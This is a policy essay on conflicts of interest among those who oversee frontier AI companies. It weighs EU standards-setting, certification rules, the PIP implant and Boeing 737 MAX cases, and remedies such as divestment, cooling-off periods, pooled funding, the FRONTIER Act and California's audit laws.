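The European Commission first told the campaigners that industry still made up the majority of participants, and that this was a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026, answering an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it instead cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

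The dispute may depend largely on how one classifies consultants. If the 24 people from consultancies count as independents, the corporate share of the campaigners' list falls from 55% to 38%. That still exceeds ANSI's one-third limit for safety standards if every company counts as a producer, but some may mainly use AI. The questionnaire's results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check them. The Commission doesn't know whom the members work for either, because the platform shows only which national standards body appointed each one.

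A headcount also doesn't show who has influence on the committee. National standards bodies cast the votes, and a multinational can join the national body in every country where it has an office. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Four EU-funded organisations represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers, but they have no vote. The workers' organisation receives about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not just AI. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, accepted that large corporations typically have more resources.

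These groups still have some influence. The small-business organisation runs the working group responsible for the risk management and quality management standards. Companies had pushed the committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard edited by a Microsoft employee, for quality management. That standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Experts on the committee objected, and the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable. The Commission's power to refuse a standard therefore matters at least as much as the balance of interests on the committee.

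Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good argument against the requirement, but it doesn't justify keeping members' employers secret. The campaigners had also asked for the experts' affiliations and the consultants' clients to be made public, which would exclude nobody. The Commission's only response about publishing the committee's membership was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

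The standards were due in August 2025 but fell behind. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October the two bodies asked for a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed the committee to skip the final vote on a draft that did well in public consultation. Any comments would then have to wait for the standard's next version. The two bodies called the measures exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the working groups and the public would still see every draft. Several committee members warned that the change could undermine consensus, the law firm CMS reported in *Speed vs Safety* (2025). Their concern is reasonable. Under ANSI's rules, a committee must try to resolve an objection before it approves a standard, and the already active experts are probably those whose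 employers can spare them.

The first standard, on quality management, came out in July 2026. It took effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A draft on risk management went out for consultation in May. The EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

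The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, ruled on the campaigners' complaint on 25 November. Her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

### Impartiality in certification

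The international standard ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers those that certify management systems, meaning a company's procedures for areas such as quality or security. Both require certifiers to keep looking for threats to their impartiality and to remove or reduce them.

The strictest rules stop certifiers from judging their own work. ISO/IEC 17065:2012 bars a body from certifying a product that it designed, made or gave advice on. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015, a person who advised a client on its management system should normally stay off that client's audits for at least two years. An AI evaluator under similar rules could not help a company design its safeguards and then certify that they work.

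Neither ISO/IEC 17021-1 nor ISO/IEC 17065 stops clients from choosing and paying their certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes this as a threat to impartiality, and the same problem arises when borrowers pay for their own credit ratings. To counter such pressure, ISO/IEC 17065 requires certifiers to consult a group, often a committee, in which no single interest predominates. If the certifier's managers ignore the group's advice, the group can take its concerns to outsiders such as regulators.

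Inspection bodies, which examine particular items such as lifts or pressure vessels, don't all have to be independent. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 sorts them into three types.

| Type | Relationship to what it inspects | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|
| A | Independent of the designer, maker, owner and user | Anyone |
| B | A separate, identifiable part of an organisation that designs, makes or uses such items | Its own organisation only |
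| C | Part of an organisation that designs, makes or uses such items, not necessarily a separate one | Its own organisation or others |

Even in a Type C body, the same person normally may not both design and inspect an item. Under this scheme, an AI company's internal safety team would be Type B at best. In-house inspection can still be useful, and customers can see from the label how independent it is, which they cannot see from the word "independent" in the White House Accord.

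*Accreditation* bodies check the certifiers. They review a certifier's procedures, watch its staff at work and can suspend its accreditation. EU law allows each member state only one national accreditation body, which may not make a profit or compete with the certifiers. Certifiers pay for their accreditation, but they generally have to use their own country's body, so they can't choose a more lenient one. Accreditors from other countries review each national body.

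### Notified bodies under the AI Act

A *notified body* is a certifier that an EU government has authorised to check products against EU law. Article 31 of the AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires notified bodies to be independent of the company whose system they assess, of anyone else with an economic interest in that system, and of the company's competitors. Their managers and assessors may not take part in designing, developing, selling or using high-risk AI systems, or do consulting that could compromise their judgement. These rules are stricter than AEF-1, which only requires evaluators to disclose a rival's stake.

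They apply to few systems, however, because most providers of high-risk AI may assess their own compliance. They don't apply to general-purpose models, which the Act covers in a separate chapter that gives notified bodies no role. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, the Commission's AI Office supervises, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. A voluntary code of practice calls for outside evaluators in many cases, but the developer selects them. A notified body would encounter a frontier model only as part of a larger system, such as a medical device that uses one.

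### The PIP breast implants

Roughly 300,000 or more women around the world received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). For years, PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. PIP's implants ruptured more often than others. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, acting as PIP's notified body, had approved the company's quality system.

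TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP hid the evidence of its fraud before the visits. TÜV Rheinland never tested an implant or examined the company's business records. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a court convicted PIP's founder and four other executives in 2013.

TÜV Rheinland says that PIP deceived it and that it met its legal obligations. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine records, but had to act on signs that a device might not comply. Courts have disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's conduct, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found it negligent.

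A conflict-of-interest rule would probably not have stopped the fraud. TÜV Rheinland did not own PIP or design its implants, so it would have passed the independence tests in the AI Act. The fees PIP paid may have discouraged awkward questions, but nobody has shown that they did. Even a certifier with no financial interest in PIP would have missed the industrial silicone if it announced its visits in advance and looked only at what PIP chose to show it. Purchase records might have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. The EU has since required notified bodies for such devices to visit unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

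### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft partly through Boeing's own employees. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's staff to check designs and approve paperwork on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer continues to pay them. Their two roles can conflict, because reporting a problem to the FAA may delay their employer's aircraft. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised staff who responded reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

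The House of Representatives' transport committee published the survey in its 2020 investigation. The committee also found that Boeing staff had discussed in 2013 how to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, because a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. An employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing said it had learned hard lessons from the accidents and had made changes.

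The FAA's own group responsible for training requirements also lacked important information. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group about how MCAS worked.

Banning Boeing employees from acting for the FAA would have removed the conflict between their two roles, and an official whose career was not at Boeing might have raised the alarm about MCAS. The ban would not have prevented the deception, because the people deceived were FAA staff who did not work for Boeing. It would also have been expensive. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself.

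Congress kept the arrangement but tightened it in 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, the FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with them can face fines. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the employees' unit had reduced opportunities for interference, but that Boeing could still retaliate against these employees through their pay and furlough ranking.

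## Which of these rules would work for frontier AI?

Medicine, auditing and product safety had many companies and large professions to draw on when they developed their conflict-of-interest rules. Frontier AI has about half a dozen companies and only a few organisations that can test their best models. Rules aimed at one person's interests, such as making evaluators sell their shares, would mostly work in AI with some changes. An evaluator's dependence on the companies it checks would be harder to fix and would take new laws or new sources of money.

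### How AI differs from older fields

Losing one client may have little effect on a large audit firm, although it will affect the partners who served that client. An AI evaluator that works with five frontier companies and loses one has lost a fifth of the companies it studies, which affects everyone who works there.

Financial auditors also have leverage that AI evaluators lack. A listed company needs a signed audit every year, so an auditor who can't see the books can refuse to sign. In the United States, a developer can release a model without anyone's signature. If it shuts an evaluator out, it misses some good publicity, but the evaluator loses its work. Evaluators have described the result to California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026): "We have to be careful, because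 we want them to let us back in."

Secrecy makes this pressure harder to detect, because readers of an AI evaluation may never see the evidence behind it.

AI company employees who donate to evaluators can stop whenever they like. Drug companies pay for much of the FDA's review work, but through fees that Congress sets, and they can't stop paying if a reviewer is strict. The AI employees also probably hold much of their wealth in their employers' shares, so a report that halved a company's share price could shrink the next year's donations.

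Evaluators who used to work at AI companies may own such shares themselves. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that these evaluators usually have to wait before they can sell.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's listing in November gave its former employees a market price for their shares and, eventually, an easy way to sell them. Existing shareholders commonly agree not to sell for a period after a listing, often about six months. After that, the main practical reason to keep the shares is tax.

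Anyone who learns important confidential information about a listed company generally may not trade its shares until that information is public. An embedded evaluator who still owns shares on the first day could therefore be unable to sell them until the work ends. Evaluators should sell before they get access, or set up a plan before then to sell on fixed dates regardless of what they later learn.

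Declarations also become harder to check once a company is listed. A private company keeps a list of its shareholders and can confirm whether an evaluator is on it. Investors in a listed company usually hold their shares through brokers, so the company often doesn't know their names. Anyone, including an evaluator's spouse, can now buy the shares or bet on their price falling, and rules written for former employees' shares need to cover both.

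A stock market listing could also make evaluators more dependent on donors from the companies they assess. Employees who can sell their shares can give away more money, and Transluce already gets a large part of its income from Anthropic's staff. If an employee sells $1 million of shares and gives the money to an evaluator, the employee no longer owns those shares, but the evaluator now has a large donor at a company it may assess.

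### An invented case

Suppose a 40-person evaluator has agreed to test a frontier company's new model. The evaluator's team lead left that company eight months ago and still owns $2 million of its shares. Employees of AI companies gave the evaluator 35% of its revenue last year. The frontier company can end the evaluator's access at any time. Nobody has behaved badly, and the lead may well be the best person for the work.

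### Disclosure

Disclosure works only if someone checks what people declare and readers know how to use the information. AI evaluators publish checklists, but no outside body routinely verifies them. Open Payments dealt with a similar problem in medicine by making companies report what they paid doctors. A register like that would suit frontier AI because few companies would have to file.

Once a year, each company could publish the fees, grants and free tokens it gave every evaluator, with the tokens valued at list price, and any shares it owned in an evaluator. It could also confirm when a former employee left and, while the company was still private, whether they held shares in it. Evaluators would disclose what the company can't know, such as job talks with a rival, a spouse's job or a donor's large stake in an AI company. They should also disclose past jobs, over a period such as the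 48 months that *PNAS* uses.

In the invented case, the evaluator's report would list the shares, the old job, the donations and the terms of access. A minister who read it would know to treat the findings with caution, but not how much to discount them. The disclosure rule might help more before the report comes out, because a lead who has to publish a $2 million shareholding has a reason to sell it.

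### Recusal and divestment

Recusal requires a substitute, which an organisation with 40 staff can probably find. The substitute shouldn't report to the lead, who could influence their pay and promotion. The lead should also stay out of tests of close rivals to the company they hold shares in, since a harsh report on a rival could raise the value of those shares. They shouldn't set thresholds that apply to every company either. There are so few frontier companies that these recusals could leave the lead with little to do.

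Selling the shares would let the lead do most of that work, but could trigger a large tax bill. A full-time government employee could defer the tax with a certificate of divestiture, but the lead can't. Congress could extend these certificates to evaluators. The cost to the Treasury would be modest because the certificates postpone the tax instead of cancelling it. The lead could also give the shares to charity, though not to one that funds the evaluator.

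If the company is private and won't arrange or approve a sale, the lead has to step aside until it does.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period has to be long enough to weaken old loyalties but short enough that people still know something useful when it ends. This is hard in AI because someone who has been away for two years may know little about how their old company now trains its models. One year seems a reasonable compromise. The lead would have to wait four more months, but waiting wouldn't remove the conflict of interest created by the shares.

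Moves from evaluators to companies are harder to control. California, where many evaluators and AI companies are based, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job. An evaluator there probably couldn't enforce a promise by its staff not to join a company they had just assessed, so such a cooling-off period would need a law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces successive versions of one of the state's new audit laws, shows that an early draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job there while they take part in the audit.

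### Balanced panels

Giving OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a seat each would do little to balance a panel, because frontier companies' interests are too similar. They compete for customers, but easier tests would save all of them money. Evaluators' interests overlap too, because they may share donors and would all gain if governments required more evaluations. A useful panel would also include people from organizations harmed when a model fails, such as insurers and hospitals, and people who disagree about how large the risks are.

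California considered such a panel while drafting its other audit law, SB 813. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft that would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI audits. Two members would have come from businesses that develop or use AI, and the others from academia, civil society, workers' groups, the state accountancy board and the attorney general's office. The final law instead gives the work to a state agency, which must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law reserves no places in these groups for workers or consumers.

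In the invented case, a balanced panel could review the evaluator's draft report. That would reduce the lead's influence over the wording, but the panel would see only the evidence the evaluator had collected.

### Assigned evaluators and pooled payment

Central assignment and payment of auditors were part of the package that cut false reports in Gujarat. That experiment covered hundreds of plants that a court order had already required to accept audits. Frontier AI has far fewer companies and evaluators. If evaluators were drawn at random from a pool of four, a company would get the same one twice in a row a quarter of the time.

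A random draw could also send biology experts to examine a company's computer security. The assigning body would do better to choose evaluators by skill and exclude anyone with a disqualifying tie. The company could object to an evaluator for stated reasons, such as a rival's stake in the evaluator, but could not pick the replacement.

Repeat checks should be easier for AI than for pollution. A factory's emissions change from week to week, but a developer can keep an exact copy of the model the first evaluator tested. A second team could repeat a fifth of the tests, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat. If the results differed by more than the normal randomness in the model's answers, the likely cause would be a difference in how the two teams tested it.

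In the invented case, an assigning body would probably send a different team or make the lead sell the shares first. Fees from the central fund could also replace some of the donations. But the company could still refuse to let the assigned team in, because a fund has no power over access.

### Public evaluators

A government evaluator can operate without gifts from AI company staff, and it can hold its employees to strict rules. But it needs competitive pay, a legal right of access and protection from politicians who want a particular answer. The EU's AI Office has legal powers of access that the British and American testing teams mostly lack.

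Bak-Coleman notes that the idea of embedded evaluators comes from the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. In the United States, these inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which gets most of its budget from compulsory fees on the industry. A plant's operator can't choose its inspectors or refuse them entry. AI companies have adopted the on-site placement without these protections.

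If the lead in the invented case worked for the US government's testing centre, the federal rules on shares and former employers would keep them off this test for now. No donors would be involved, but the lead might worry about a White House that wanted the model released.

### What the personal rules leave in place

| Tool | $2 million of shares | Job left eight months ago | 35% of revenue from AI company staff | Access revocable at will |
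|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers know; the lead may decide to sell | Readers know | Readers know | Readers know |
| Recusal of the lead | Solved for this assessment | Solved for this assessment | Remains | Remains |
| Divestment | Solved | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| One-year cooling-off period | Remains | Weaker after four more months | Remains | Remains |
| Balanced panel | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker if the members have other funders | Remains |
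| Assigned evaluator, pooled payment | Solved if the assigning body screens for shares | Solved if it screens for past jobs | Weaker if fees replace gifts | Remains without a law |
| Public evaluator | Solved once the lead sells | Mostly solved after a year | Solved | Remains where access is voluntary |

Suppose the lead sells the shares, waits out the year, declares everything and then hands the work to a colleague who has never worked for an AI company. About 14 jobs still depend on gifts from AI company staff, and the company can still end the project at any time. The colleague therefore has the same reasons as the lead to avoid upsetting the donors or the company.

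Better contracts could reduce both problems without a new law. Donors could commit several years of money in advance, so they couldn't withdraw it after a harsh report. The evaluator could accept no more than, say, 5% of its revenue as gifts from any one company's staff. The company could promise access for a fixed term and agree to give notice and a public explanation if it ended access early. It could still decline to renew, but would have to announce that decision publicly.

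Voluntary promises can weaken, however, as Mowshowitz suspected had happened to Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

### An inspectorate for AI auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes private auditors with deep access to companies' confidential information. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and cooling-off periods would apply to people moving between auditors and AI companies in either direction. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A nonprofit modelled on the US audit inspectorate, with government-approved standards, could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

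The paper is a proposal with no legal force. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work under the plan, though the paper notes that listed authors don't necessarily endorse all of it. The plan's biggest weakness is that a company could still choose and pay its auditor. The paper calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but none of its eight recommended next steps would introduce one.

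Brundage and colleagues also rank audits on four levels by how much confidence they justify. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two aren't yet feasible. Until they are, even an auditor with no conflicts of interest would have to take some of what the company says on trust.

### A pooled assessment fund

Koivula and Tlaie would take the choice of assessor away from the companies. Each leading developer would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the assessors. An assessor would have to stop working with a company after a set period. At 2025 spending levels, they estimate that each company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. If the evaluator in the invented case cost $20 million a year to run, five contributions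 of $25 million could pay for six evaluators of that size.

Nobody has set up such a fund. Under the proposal, an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. The companies would no longer pay their assessors directly, but they would still share an interest in easy tests. If contributions were voluntary, they could also threaten to leave together. A compulsory fee, like the one that funds the US audit inspectorate, would remove that threat. The fund would also need legal backing to get its assessors access to the companies.

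### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, would give evaluators that help. Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The largest would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether those frameworks are adequate, with a report at least every six months.

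Neither the developer nor its yearly auditor could have a financial interest in the other. That would rule out a developer's stake in its own auditor, which Anthropic's no-equity rule for embedded evaluators does not cover. The auditor could charge a fee, but not one that depended on the results. The audit report would have to list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

The conflict rules for licensed verifiers don't exist yet. A new official in the Commerce Department would write them within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The rules would have to cover verifiers' funding and their staff's independence from the AI industry. The evaluator in the invented case might lose its licence over the 35%, or might only have to report it, depending on how strict the official was.

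The bill is much firmer on access. A developer that denied its verifier information the verifier reasonably needed could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The verifier's report would reach the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The government could also order an extra assessment to check an earlier one, which would allow something like Gujarat's back-checks.

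But each developer would still choose its own verifier, and nothing in the bill's section on verification stops it from switching to a more lenient one. Licensed verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries that they caused through wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations might take on the work. But immunity means verifiers have less to lose from giving a false pass, so the main deterrent would be the threat of losing their licence.

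LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers over third-party audits, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That would be a serious loss if the federal conflict rules proved weak.

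### California's audit laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two AI audit laws on 9 September 2026, with OpenAI's support, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

From January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register. A registered auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other tie "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence, but a reasonable fee doesn't count as such a tie. It may not check its own work, or assign someone to audit a former employer within 12 months of leaving if their old job involved the subject of the audit. In the invented case, the 12-month rule would probably keep the lead off the team for another four months, and the shares would keep them off for longer.

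SB 813 gives the state until January 2028 to set criteria for a more select group of verifiers. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), these verifiers may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, but not fees that depend on the result. Every year, they must report any funding changes that affect their independence.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that the two laws would create a California-specific system while national and international standards were still developing. The laws' narrow scope is a bigger problem. SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier, and AB 1405 applies only to audits that check compliance with state law. An embedded evaluator who studies a model's dangerous capabilities at the company's invitation could fall outside both. Neither law guarantees access or stops a company from choosing its own auditor.

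SB 813 also makes an audit relevant, though not conclusive, when someone sues over harm from an AI system. A company could therefore use a friendly auditor's report in its defence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than people.

### Would strict rules exclude the only competent people?

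Some people will object that rules like these would exclude the only experts who can do the work. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, accept that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies. But they argue that METR, Apollo Research, cybersecurity firms and the big audit firms already have much of what evaluations need, and that more people would enter the field if the law created demand for them. Freedman heads Fathom, which sponsored SB 813. According to *SB 813*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version, Fathom hoped to become one of the organisations that the bill would have authorised. Fathom may therefore have had an interest in this argument, but METR's work inside Anthropic shows that the claim about outside expertise is at least partly right.

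The objection that these rules exclude experts is much stronger against some rules than others. A rule that evaluators must sell their shares excludes only people who refuse to sell or can't. A one-year wait for former employees only delays them. A permanent ban on former employees would be a mistake, because it would exclude many of the people who know how to find out what a model can do.

Evaluators can also use experts who have conflicts without letting them decide the result, for example by building teams in which most members, including the leader, have no ties to the company. In the invented case, the lead could design some of the tests while a colleague chose which to run and wrote the conclusions.

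The lead could instead act as a witness and tell the team which records to ask for and where the company's safeguards used to be weak, as far as any remaining confidentiality duties allowed. The team would keep a written record of the advice, and the lead would leave before the team discussed the findings. The advice could still steer the team away from something embarrassing, so the team should put the same questions to someone with no stake in the company.

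A second review is more expensive, but it catches more problems. Suppose the lead scores 100 borderline test results and is too lenient on ten of them. If a colleague without ties rescored 20 at random, there would be about a 90% chance of including at least one of those ten. Rescoring would not reveal tests that the lead never ran, so the reviewer should also get a few days with the model to run their own.

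### Which tools suit which overseers

| Tool | Directors and trustees | Third-party evaluators | Advisory panels | Government staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Add grants to a trustee's employer | Add past jobs, job talks, free tokens and donors' stakes; have companies report too | Publish every member's declaration | Publish waivers with dollar amounts |
| Recusal | Works for contracts; works poorly for releases, which affect every shareholder | Works if the substitute doesn't report to the person stepping aside | Works; publish who sat out what | Works if the agency has enough experts |
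| Divestment | Suits those who decide on safety; other directors can keep shares | Works well if they sell before getting access | Suits independent experts, not representatives | Works well; extend tax deferral to part-time advisers |
| Cooling-off period | Useful before a trustee takes a company job | One year before assessing a former employer; a law for moves the other way | Useful for experts who recently left a company | Useful in both directions |
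| Balanced panel | Little use for a board with duties to one company | Hire several evaluators with different funders and views | Essential, with company staff as witnesses | Useful for advice on test standards |
| Assigned evaluator, pooled payment | Doesn't apply, though a separate trust can choose directors | The best remedy for dependence on fees; needs a legal right of access | A public body can choose and pay members | Compulsory fees could fund the agency |
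| Public evaluator | Gives the board a second opinion | Can repeat a sample of their tests | Can supply evidence that companies didn't select | Needs legal access and protection from political pressure |
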